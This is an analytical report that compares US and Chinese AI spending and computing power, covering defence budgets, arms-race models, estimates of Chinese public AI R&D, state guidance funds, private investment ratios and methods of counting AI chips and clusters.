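Counting only the regular bills for 2027, growth from 2026 is about 9%, both for the Defense Department alone and for national defence as a whole. Dividing the $1.1 trillion in those bills by the $1.055 trillion base gives only about 4%, the rate that Wallace considered normal, but this compares Defense Department money in 2027 with all national defence money in 2026.

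Wallace also adjusted for inflation. If prices rise by 3%, the full request means real growth of about 38%, well above his range for arms races, and the regular money means about 6%, slightly above normal. The verdict on the United States therefore depends on whether one counts declared or appropriated money. Growth was already close to his arms-race range the previous year. Travis Sharp of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, another Washington think tank, calculated real growth of 9.5% for a 2026 Pentagon budget near $1 trillion (Sharp, in *Unstable Equilibrium*). Averaged over the two years, growth would be between 7 and 8% a year with regular money alone and about 23% with the full request.

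The 28% comparison leaves the one-time money out of both years, which suits anyone who wants to show a surge, but the Pentagon is still spending that money. The Senate committee found that almost a year after Congress passed it, officials had committed only half of it to contracts and other uses. If, for illustration, the Pentagon committed $75 billion of it in fiscal 2026 and another $75 billion in fiscal 2027, total commitments would rise from about $975 billion to $1,225 billion, or 26%, even without another reconciliation bill. The actual split could be quite different, since the Pentagon has until fiscal 2029 to commit the money. Wallace wrote about outlays, the sums a government actually pays, and the figures for fiscal 2027 will not be complete until after it ends in September 2027.

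### China's budget and AI contracts

An arms race requires abnormal growth in military spending on both sides. China's declared defence budget rose by 7.2% in each year from 2023 to 2025 and by about 7% in 2026, to roughly 1.9 trillion yuan (around $275 billion). Consumer prices in China barely rose between 2023 and 2025, so real growth in those years was close to the declared rate. That is above the 4 to 5% that Wallace called normal but below the 10% at which he thought an arms race began.

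The Pentagon estimated in its 2024 report on China's armed forces that their actual spending was 40 to 90% above the declared budget, partly because the budget leaves out some research and equipment. The declared growth rate is still accurate if the omitted share stays constant. If that share rises each year, the declared rate is too low, and no public source can rule that out.

On the declared figures, the United States and China are not in an arms race in Wallace's sense, even if Congress provides all the money Trump has requested, because only American spending would grow at an abnormal rate. Wallace's index might still indicate one. With the full request, multiplying American growth of 38% by Chinese growth of 7% gives 266, far above the 100 that two countries growing at 10% would score. With regular money alone, the product is about 42. His smoothing would reduce the effect of a single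 year's jump, but the example shows why an analyst should check both countries' growth rates before multiplying them.

China publishes no total for military AI spending, so researchers have estimated it from contracts. The best-known study is *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They searched more than 18,300 contracts from 2020 by Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies, and found 343 for AI-related equipment, about 2%. They estimated that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems, or about 0.9% of China's declared defence budget for 2020. That is close to the 0.7% that Scharre reported for the United States, although CSET counted equipment purchases and Bloomberg Government counted research.

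The study gives a good idea of what the Chinese armed forces were buying, such as autonomous vehicles and tools for analysing intelligence, but a weaker idea of how much they spent. Secret contracts do not appear in public records, and companies may label ordinary software as AI to win business. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a CSET team led by Cole McFaul returned to Chinese procurement notices and collected 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes remained important suppliers, but private firms and civilian universities also won contracts.

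The two teams built their collections separately, so a change in search terms or in what the armed forces publish could account for much of the difference between 343 contracts in 2020 and an average of more than 1,400 awards a year. A count of contracts is also a poor guide to their value. The second study is better evidence of a wider range of suppliers than of any particular rate of spending growth. There is therefore no American or Chinese series for military AI to which Wallace's thresholds can be applied.

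### Testing whether one side reacts to the other

The classic way to test whether rivalry causes the growth comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who studied the causes of war between the 1920s and his death in 1953. He described two rivals with a pair of equations, in which x is one country's level of arms, y is the other's, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which they change:

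dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The terms with a and b represent fatigue, since the expense of a large arsenal makes further increases harder to sustain. The constants g and h represent grievances or ambitions that would lead a country to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

In these equations, a reaction need not lead to a spiral. If fatigue outweighs reaction, so that a × b is greater than k × l, both arsenals settle at a stable level. Suppose a and b are 0.2, k and l are 0.1, and g and h are 10. Each arsenal then settles at 100 units, where a reaction of 10 plus a grievance of 10 equals a fatigue of 20. If k and l rise to 0.3, reaction outweighs fatigue and both arsenals grow without limit. An arms race in Wallace's sense is closer to this second case, at least while it lasts.

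To test for a reaction, a researcher estimates k and l from historical data, usually by checking whether a country's spending changes more after its rival's spending has been high, allowing for its own earlier spending. A value of k clearly above zero would be evidence that the first country reacts to the second. Each equation has three unknowns, so the researcher needs many years of figures for both countries, in constant prices and with stable definitions. The researcher also needs data on wars, economic growth and technical advances to rule out a common cause.

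Military AI budgets fall far short of these requirements. The United States has one year with a separate autonomy request, followed by another with different categories, and China has two collections of contracts. Total military budgets go back decades, so the test can be run on them, but a positive result would not show that AI had anything to do with the reaction. Another difficulty is that governments react to what they believe about a rival. During the missile gap, American politicians were responding to Soviet missiles that did not exist, and an equation using the true Soviet numbers would have missed the cause of their alarm.

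### China, Ukraine and Iran

There is not enough data for Richardson's method, so the best available evidence is the timing of the 2027 request and what officials wrote and said about it. They regularly mentioned China. Fox News reported that the administration justified the $1.5 trillion by citing growing threats from China, Russia and other adversaries. The Senate committee named China first in a list that also included Russia, Iran and North Korea. On AI, the Pentagon said it needed its new projects "to stay ahead of our adversaries" but did not name those adversaries.

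Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped to present the budget, gave a more specific reason for the drones. He said that the United States needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. The Pentagon's budget overview likewise attributes its plan to buy small drones in bulk to "lessons learned from recent conflicts." This reaction to what works in battle would make sense even if China had bought no drones, although the United States might want them for a war with China.

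The war with Iran cannot explain the headline figure, because Trump had signalled an increase of about 44% before the war began (Fortune, 2026). The war did add to the pressure for money. In June the White House sent Congress a separate request that included $67.1 billion for the Pentagon, mostly for war-related costs. Nearly $12 billion of that was for drones, satellites, advanced computing and other priorities. The 2027 request also contains money to replace missile interceptors that American forces had fired over the previous year. Even if the war accounted for all the growth, it would not amount to an arms race with Iran, whose military capabilities are not comparable to America's.

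Domestic aims account for a good part of the rest. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Spending Proposals in the President’s 2027 Budget* (2026) describes the $350 billion as mainly for the defence industry and new technology, particularly drones and AI infrastructure. The Pentagon requested $113 billion for the defence industry, citing both the needs of a war and the president's plans to bring manufacturing back to the United States. It asked for another $36 billion, mostly to repair barracks and other buildings. The Senate committee saw the increase partly as making up for earlier budgets that had not kept pace with inflation. Wallace would have excluded growth of this kind because it does not come from competition with a rival.

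The industrial spending is hard to classify because Richardson's equations have no term for dependence on a rival's supply chain. The Pentagon wants $48.7 billion for critical minerals, including rare earths, to reduce its reliance on foreign suppliers. China dominates rare earth refining, so the request is partly a response to China, but to its control of the supply chain rather than the size of its arsenal.

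Future budgets could show better than official statements whether American military AI spending has risen because of the wars in Ukraine and Iran or because of competition with China. If American spending on drones fell after those wars ended while Chinese purchases kept rising, competition with China would be a poor explanation for the increase. If the Pentagon kept asking for more drones and computing capacity after both wars, and its requests followed new evidence of Chinese purchases, the case that it was reacting to China would be much stronger. To make this comparison possible, the Pentagon would have to keep the same budget categories for several years, which it has not yet done.

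## Government and private AI spending: declared sums and estimates of what was spent

China publishes no total for its civilian or military AI spending, so claims about either rest on estimates. One of the most repeated came from VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, who said in July 2018 that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would be spending at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publicly explain her method or say whether the money came from the government or from companies. Commentators soon treated the $70 billion as public money for research. A 2019 article in The Hill compared it with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in the next fiscal year, which made China's spending look about 17 times as large.

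### Public research spending in 2018

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, written for Georgetown's CSET, Acharya and Arnold (2019) checked this reading against China's own accounts. They looked only at research and development (R&D), which covers basic research, applied research and the development of new products, but not the purchase of finished systems such as surveillance cameras.

Acharya and Arnold started with the Chinese Ministry of Finance's report for 2018. National and local governments spent 832.7 billion yuan on science and technology that year, or $120.7 billion at 6.9 yuan to the dollar. Three lines in the report correspond to R&D and add up to 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion). None of them mentions AI, so Acharya and Arnold had to find a plausible AI share for each.

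The estimate for basic research is based on grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such research. A search of its 2018 grants for phrases such as "machine learning" found 1,268, worth 3.1% of the money. The foundation's own breakdown of its main programme gave 1.2% for AI, or 3.2% for AI and automation together. The final estimate of AI's share was 1 to 3%.

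For applied research and development, Acharya and Arnold used the National Key R&D Programmes, through which the government invites bids for practical projects. The calls they collected, from October 2018 to August 2019, described 594 projects. Of these, 22 explicitly mentioned AI or intelligent systems, and 85 qualified under a looser standard that also accepted words such as "smart" and "robot". The calls gave no budgets for individual projects, so Acharya and Arnold divided each programme's money equally among its projects and estimated AI's share of the funding at 3% under the strict standard and 13% under the looser one. They cut the upper figure to 10% because many of the projects that met the looser standard were for robots or smart infrastructure, where much of the money would go to hardware.

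The ministry's total also included 308.8 billion yuan that it did not assign to any line. Earlier researchers had presumed that some of this money was military. To get an upper limit, Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it was military, that about 60% of it was R&D, and that AI's share was 1–10%. They had no evidence that the armed forces favoured AI more or less than civilian agencies did.

| Budget line, 2018 | Total | Assumed AI share | Estimated AI R&D |
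|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 billion yuan | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 billion yuan | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Presumed military R&D | Up to 185 billion yuan | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| All AI R&D | | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

They had "very low certainty" in the range in the last row and said to read it only as an order of magnitude. They had low to moderate confidence that China spent a few billion dollars, and moderate to high confidence that it did not spend tens of billions. Their greater confidence in the ceiling makes sense because it comes from the ministry's totals, while the range depends on AI's share of spending, the weak part of the estimate. Spending $30 billion on AI in 2018 would have taken nearly half of China's civilian public R&D, and Jamieson's figure of $70 billion exceeds the total.

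Jamieson's number may still be right for something else, such as all purchases of AI systems by companies and agencies. Acharya and Arnold's figures are evidence against the way commentators used it. They also make it hard to accept Alexandr Wang's claim to Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, if he meant public R&D. American agencies planned to spend about $5 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, roughly $4 billion of it at the Pentagon. The top of the Chinese range is 1.7 times that total, although Wang was speaking some years later.

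The estimate depends heavily on the table's row for applied research and development, which makes up between two-thirds and four-fifths of the total. The AI share of that row is based on a few dozen short project descriptions, mostly of work the government funded after 2018.

### A second count

Two months later, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the US government, published a narrower study, *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*. They asked how much Chinese spending could fairly be compared with the official US figure for civilian AI research. They counted only central government spending on projects that were mainly about AI under the US government's definition, which puts robotics and data management in separate categories.

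The researchers found $138 million in Chinese government AI spending, which they presented as a lower bound. About $32 million came from the science foundation and $24 million from the key programmes. The other $82 million was their rough estimate of the AI part of a megaproject that the government launched in 2018. Officials had announced 870 million yuan for its 16 research tasks, so the researchers divided the money equally and counted the ten tasks that met the definition. That budget covered several years, so the $138 million is not a sum for 2018 alone. The comparable US figure was a request for $654 million for fiscal 2020.

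Colvin and colleagues at IDA found that roughly 1% of the science foundation's money went to AI, which matches the bottom of CSET's range. Both studies also reject guidance funds as a measure of R&D. For the key programmes, Colvin and colleagues found 0.7%, while CSET had 3 to 13% before rounding. Most of this gap comes from using keywords to identify AI projects. The IDA team's own search found 61 projects, but after reading the descriptions they judged only 11 to be mainly about AI.

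If IDA's shares replace CSET's in the table, civilian AI R&D comes to about 3.3 billion yuan, or $470 million, instead of $1.7 to $5.7 billion. Colvin and colleagues on the IDA team declined to give a national total because the foundation and the key programmes account for only about 10% of Chinese civilian public R&D, and they considered the other 90% too opaque to analyse. Both teams had also chosen programmes that they knew to fund AI, so their shares may be too high for the rest of the budget. The calculation still shows that the definition of AI alone can change the estimate by a factor of between three and twelve. Neither definition gives a total in the tens of billions of dollars for 2018.

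### Chinese public spending now

Later writers have kept using CSET's estimate for 2018, though it is a poor guide to spending in 2026. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites it as "up to US$10 billion", the most CSET considered possible, and adds that spending has grown rapidly since, without giving a figure.

Chinese public R&D grew by about 12.7% a year between 2011 and 2017. If public AI R&D had grown at that rate from CSET's range for 2018, it would have reached between $4.6 billion and $19 billion in 2025. AI's share of the budget has probably risen too, since the science foundation's AI grants roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018. If the share had also doubled by 2025, the range would be about $9 billion to $39 billion. These rough extrapolations are not estimates of what China spent, but they show that CSET's argument for ruling out tens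 of billions in 2018 does not rule out that much today. A confident figure for current Chinese public AI research, high or low, would need evidence that the 2018 studies don't provide.

Research is only part of what governments spend on AI. Beraja and colleagues put Chinese government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year. The largest sums people quote come from guidance funds.

### How a guidance fund works

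A city, province or ministry that announces a guidance fund pledges part of the target amount and asks state-owned companies, banks and private investors for the rest. A manager uses whatever money is raised to buy shares in companies, either directly or through other funds.

To attract partners, the government usually gives up part of its profit. Suppose it invests $20 million, its partners invest $80 million, and the shares double in value to $200 million. If the agreement caps the government's gain at 10%, it gets back $22 million and the partners share $178 million. If the companies fail, the government and its partners all lose money. The government's usual share of a fund is unclear. Acharya and Arnold describe a small public pledge that draws in much larger sums, while Beraja and colleagues write that the government generally supplies the majority. Either way, only part of a fund's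 target is public money.

Funds may not have raised the sums they declare as targets. By the end of 2018, Chinese authorities had announced more than a thousand funds with combined targets of over $1.7 trillion, but committed capital was about $584 billion, roughly a third of that. Some targets were never realistic. Hubei province planned for one fund to attract a trillion yuan, about a third of the province's annual output. Shanghai's AI fund began work in August 2019 with a tenth of its $15 billion target. Fund managers then typically take up to ten years to invest the money they raise.

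American commentators compared a $15 billion fund in Tianjin with annual federal spending on AI research. Colvin and colleagues noted that the sum was a target, came from a city, had no clear annual rate and was not for R&D. Much of it was for robotics and smart manufacturing.

CSET estimated how much 48 guidance funds that seemed to focus on AI or other advanced technology invested in AI companies in 2018. The funds had a combined target of $628 billion. If they had raised a third of that, like guidance funds in general, they held at most $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that in 2018, which would have been unusually fast, they spent about $40 billion. If 5 to 20% of that went to AI companies, they invested $2 to $8 billion in AI, or at most about 1% of the announced total. The IDA team found about $6 billion of venture capital from all sources going into Chinese AI firms in 2018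 in commercial databases, and took this as a ceiling on what guidance funds could have invested. CSET's upper figure is above that ceiling, although the databases may have missed some state deals.

### Where the $184 billion went

Beraja and three other economists at MIT, Harvard and Oxford replaced these assumptions with records of actual investments. They combined two commercial databases of venture capital deals with China's company register, which lists shareholders. They found 1,863 government funds, which sent 73% of their money through other funds, so the economists traced shareholdings through up to four layers until they reached an operating company. This let them link more than 90% of the money to particular firms.

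The study identified AI firms by searching the business descriptions in the register for 13 terms, including "machine learning" but also "big data" and "automation". About 1.4 million firms matched. Between 2000 and 2023, government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 of them, an average of about $19 million each.

This is the best available measure of state investment in Chinese AI firms, but it probably overstates the money that went to AI. A factory supplier that listed "automation" among its activities would count as an AI firm, and all the money it received would count as AI investment, whatever it was spent on. The paper's totals are also hard to reconcile. The economists describe $912 billion both as the funds' capital and as the sum they invested, and say that AI firms received 23% of the investment. But 23% of $912 billion is $210 billion, which does not match the paper's total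 for AI firms. The figures would be consistent if the funds had $912 billion and the team traced about $800 billion of investments, though the paper does not say so. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, wrongly reports that the money went to 1.4 million AI firms, which is the number in the register.

Beraja and colleagues do not name individual recipients of government funds. They found that government funds put a larger share of their money than private investors did into poorer inland provinces, where private venture capital is scarce. Government funds also chose weaker firms than private investors did, measured by the number of major AI software products a firm had produced. Before any investment, government-funded firms had produced about one more product than unfunded firms founded in the same year and province,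 and privately funded firms about three more. By 2023 these leads had grown to about 7 and 18.

After investment, software output rose by around 500% at government-funded firms and around 400% at privately funded firms. But the government-funded firms started from a lower base and still ended with much less software. Beraja and colleagues argue that this record does not fit the view that officials simply wasted the money or gave it to friends. However, funds may have picked firms that were about to grow anyway, and a count of software products does not measure their quality.

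Government and private investors both funded 4,115 firms, and in 71% of these the government invested first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when the money had arrived through another fund, and the effect was strongest for firms that had produced little software. The economists think that officials were passing on information, either about the firm or about which firms future policy would favour. They accept that the chance to benefit from political connections may also have attracted private investors, and they leave open whether the gains were worth the cost.

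In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. This is declared spending, so it should be treated the same way as the old targets. If the fund raises all of the money, invests it over ten years and gives AI the 23% share in the study, AI firms would receive about $3 billion a year. If it raises only a third, they would receive about $1 billion a year.

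### Private investment in 2025

The most widely quoted comparison of private AI investment comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. The figures, from the data company Quid, cover private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude takeovers and stock market listings.

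The ratio of American to Chinese private AI investment was unusually high in 2025. American investment grew by 160% that year and Chinese investment by 32%, which implies a ratio of about 12 in 2024. From 2013 to 2025 as a whole, the ratio was 5.7, with $757.3 billion invested in the United States and $131.8 billion in China. A few very large deals account for part of the increase in 2025. OpenAI's $40 billion round alone was more than three times the total private investment in Chinese AI companies that year.

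The comparison also favours the United States because it counts private investment, through which American AI companies raise much of their money, but omits state money, on which Chinese companies rely more. Stanford HAI acknowledges this, citing the $184 billion in Chinese state money. Adding that sum to the Chinese total since 2013 reduces the American lead from 5.7 times to about 2.4 times. This adjustment favours China, since some of the state money dates from before 2013 and some firms with both kinds of backing may appear in both datasets.

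### How the ratio changes

The ratio for 2025 alone depends on how much state money is added. Spreading the $184 billion over the decade before 2023, when most of the investment probably took place, gives about $18 billion a year. For the United States, Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion of public AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, or $1.7 billion a year. Adding both annual amounts lowers the ratio from 23 to about 9. Replacing the $18 billion with CSET's 2018 figure of $2 to $8 billion for state funds gives a ratio between 14 and 20.

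Companies' own capital spending is a much larger omission, especially for the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) estimates that big American technology companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. That estimate is close to those four companies' total capital spending, so it probably includes some warehouses and ordinary servers. Some of the money also goes abroad. Microsoft, for example, pledged $17.5 billion for India that year.

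A Chinese total is harder to establish, partly because ByteDance, one of the largest spenders, is private and publishes no full accounts. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. Assuming three companies spend at that rate, they would invest roughly $50 billion a year between them. This assumption matters because including capital spending narrows the American lead if Chinese companies spent more than about $45 billion and widens it if they spent less.

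The last adjustment is for prices, because wages, rents and building work cost less in China, and a sum in yuan buys more there than it would in America if converted at the market rate. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity (PPP), the exchange rate at which a broad basket of goods would cost the same in both countries. For China it has recently been around 3.5 yuan to the dollar, half the market rate of about 7, so converting at PPP doubles the dollar value of Chinese spending. CSET's range of 13.5 to 57.5 billion yuan for 2018 becomes roughly $4 to $16 billion instead of $2 to $8 billion.

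Purchasing power parity (PPP) conversion suits salaries better than chips. Chinese laboratories pay local wages, but they pay at least as much as American laboratories for advanced chips, and export controls can raise the price. If applying PPP to all Chinese AI spending would double the total, but half of that spending goes on equipment at world prices, the correction should add 50% rather than 100%.

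| What the comparison includes, 2025 | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | $286 billion | $12 billion | 23 |
| Plus public money | $288 billion | $31 billion | 9 |
| Plus companies' capital spending | $708 billion | $81 billion | 9 |
| With half of Chinese spending at PPP | $708 billion | $121 billion | 6 |
| With all Chinese spending at PPP | $708 billion | $162 billion | 4 |

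Only the first row compares the two countries on the same basis. The public spending figures combine averages from earlier years, and China's capital spending is the assumed $50 billion. If it was $100 billion, the last ratio would be below 3. The totals also include some dollars twice, because an AI company that raises money from investors may pay it to a cloud provider, which spends it on data centres. America spends more than China in every row, but the claim that it outspends China 23 to 1 on AI is based on only one channel of finance in one exceptional year.

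## Measuring how much AI computing power each country has

Counting chips avoids the double counting that can occur when analysts add up spending, because each chip is in only one place at a time. It also avoids the choice of exchange rate, since an Nvidia H100 does the same arithmetic wherever it is. However, no government publishes a reliable count, and most owners keep theirs secret. Researchers therefore add up chip sales, list publicly disclosed large clusters, measure the power supply of data centres, or estimate computing power from the models that developers have trained. Their estimates of American computing power range from about 3 to about 13 times China's, largely because they count different things.

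### H100-equivalents and training runs

An AI chip's speed depends on how many binary digits, or bits, it uses to store each number. Calculations with 8-bit numbers are faster than those with 16-bit numbers but less exact. The H100 performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. In *AI Chip Owners*, the research institute Epoch AI converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their 8-bit speed by the H100's. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch uses its 16-bit speed instead, so a chip that is as fast as the H100 with 16-bit numbers counts as only half an H100.

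An analyst who knows how long a training run lasted can work out its total compute. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each rated at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, for 90 days at 35% of rated speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7,776,000 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

The 35% figure is the least certain part of this calculation because developers rarely publish it. The same run would total 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 25% and 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 45%.

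### Chip sales

Chip sales data give the widest coverage, because a handful of companies design nearly all advanced AI chips and most of them report their revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* combines earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage to estimate how many chips of each type Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold or put to use. Epoch AI first estimated the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and by April 2026 its estimate was about 20 million.

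Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners. According to its *Methodology*, Nvidia has attributed about half of its data centre revenue to its four or five largest customers. Epoch splits this half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each customer's capital spending. China's share is easier to estimate because Nvidia designed special models for China to comply with American export rules, and Epoch counts all of Huawei's Ascend chips as Chinese.

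According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the four largest American owners.

These figures have several errors. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so a chip can enter the total months before anyone switches it on. Cumulative sales also include chips that have since failed. Epoch leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that these makers account for about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world total.

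Mistakes in the accounts can be larger than that. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch then thought all Chinese companies owned. It made little difference to the American share, but it shows how uncertain small national totals are.

### Known clusters

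The best-known inventory of individual sites comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). They defined an AI supercomputer as a group of AI chips on one campus that, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. They ran automated web searches for every 12-day period from January 2019 to March 2025, used a language model to extract names and chip counts, and checked the candidates by hand. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. The team did not publish its Chinese search method because websites cited in earlier reports had removed their information or begun to spread malware. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check that part.

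The dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues contains about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the dataset's combined performance and China about 15%. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

The size of the American lead depends on the unit of measurement. In 16-bit arithmetic, American systems had 9.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second and Chinese systems 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup>, a ratio of 4.8. In H100-equivalents, the totals were 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of 7.7, which the paper rounds up to "almost 9 times". Part of the difference between the two ratios probably comes from Chinese systems for which the researchers had only a 16-bit speed, since these count for half as much in H100-equivalents.

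Low coverage matters less if it is equally low everywhere. Suppose the researchers had found 15% of capacity in every country except China, where they had found only 7.5%. China's true share would then be about 26% rather than 15%, and the American lead over China would be 2.5 to 1 rather than 5 to 1. If they had instead found 7.5% of American capacity and 15% everywhere else, the United States would have 86% and China 9%, a ratio of 10 to 1.

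Pilz and colleagues checked for this kind of bias. They compared their Chinese total with the market research firm IDC's estimate for the whole country and found that they had covered 10 to 20% of it each year from 2020 to 2024, with 20% at the end of 2024. They also compared their worldwide chip counts with production estimates, which gave a global coverage of 9 to 12.5%. If both figures are right, they found a larger fraction of Chinese capacity than of capacity elsewhere, which would make the true American lead greater than 5 to 1.

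The coverage of individual companies suggests instead that Chinese clusters are more under-reported. The dataset includes 3% of the advanced Nvidia chips that ByteDance reportedly owns and none of Tencent's, against an average of about 15% for the eight large companies that the researchers checked. These figures probably understate Chinese coverage because they leave out systems with known performance but unknown chip type, many of which are Chinese. The dataset also includes less than 4% of Google's own chips, which Google uses internally and rarely describes, and Google owns more AI compute than any other company. The evidence therefore does not settle which country's clusters are more under-reported.

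A single site can also shift a country's total. Colossus, xAI's cluster in Tennessee, had 200,000 chips, almost a quarter of the American total. China's share rose from 20% in 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, but the researchers could not tell whether the rise and fall were real or only reflected which systems they had found.

### Power and satellite images

A company can hide its chip orders more easily than a data center that uses as much electricity as a city. Analysts look for cooling equipment and electrical substations in satellite images, and read building permits and grid applications, to estimate how much power a site can use. They then estimate the number of chips from the power.

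Pilz and colleagues made the same calculation in reverse, estimating a cluster's peak power from its chips. They multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.03 to allow for other computing equipment and by about 1.1 for cooling and electrical losses. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so each one needs about 1.6 kilowatts at the site. By that measure, a 100-megawatt data centre could power about 64,000 H100s.

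Estimating a data center's computing power from its electricity use requires knowing which chips it contains, and satellite images can't show that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, which Epoch converts into 103,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Each gigawatt therefore supplied about 1.8 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2023, because newer chips do more with the same power. Assuming the wrong chip generation would cause an error of similar size. Chinese chips generally need more power for the same rated speed, so comparing countries by power alone overstates China's computing power.

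Most public inventories of data centres are also incomplete. Epoch says its Frontier AI Data Centers hub, which maps many of the largest sites, covers a minority of the world's compute. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented capacity worldwide in 2024, of which 9.2 gigawatts, or 67%, were in the United States. Its 2030 figure for China, which includes publicly disclosed plans, is only 2.5 gigawatts.

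That Chinese figure is too low to be credible. Epoch's estimates, which include smuggled chips, imply that China already had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. These would need about 2.2 gigawatts if they were as efficient as OpenAI's chips, and they probably need more because they are probably less efficient. The inventory must therefore be missing many Chinese sites, so using it to compare the two countries would overstate the American lead.

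### Training compute of published models

Some analysts add up the compute that each country's developers used to train their models, instead of counting chips. They can estimate a model's training compute with a calculation like the one above, or from the model's size and the amount of text it processed. In a chart by Dror Poleg, a writer on technology and economics, the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch's database of notable models. If developers from several countries made a model together, the chart splits its compute equally among those countries.

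This method captures only what developers disclose or outsiders can infer, and only a small part of the stock. The training run in the worked example used 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the world total. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times the performance needed for the largest training runs. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went into experiments rather than final training runs.

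A country could have a great deal of compute but use little of it for published models. It could also have little compute but be credited with a lot if its developers rented chips abroad, because the method assigns each model to its developer's country, wherever the chips were.

### Why the TOP500 ranking misleads

The TOP500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers updated twice a year since 1993, has serious faults as a measure for comparing countries' AI compute. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) used it to estimate national compute capacity and found that four countries held 74% of the listed systems and capacity in 2023.

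Entry to the TOP500 list of supercomputers is voluntary. Companies must interrupt their machines' paid work to run the test, and cloud companies gain little by revealing what they own, so most large clusters built for AI are missing. El Capitan, a public cluster at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, led the list until June 2026, but Pilz and colleagues estimated that it had only 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus in 16-bit arithmetic.

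The TOP500 test is also the wrong one for AI, because it has machines solve linear equations with 64-bit numbers. AI developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, for which AI chips have special circuits. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar TOP500 scores, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic because it uses Nvidia H100s, while Fugaku has no AI chips.

Chinese operators stopped submitting systems, probably to avoid American sanctions. Pilz and colleagues date the withdrawal to 2022, while Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates it to 2023. Any count of Chinese systems since then depends on what operators chose to disclose as well as on what China has built.

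The TOP500 ranking can be a misleading guide to AI computing power. In June 2026, a Chinese machine called LineShine entered the list at number one, with 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second). According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it uses only general-purpose processors, without dedicated AI circuits. On a test that includes less precise arithmetic and is closer to AI work, LineShine came fourth, with less than half of El Capitan's score. Jimmy Goodrich, who studies technology policy at the University of California, told Reuters that it "would not crack the top five" if the big cloud companies submitted their systems.

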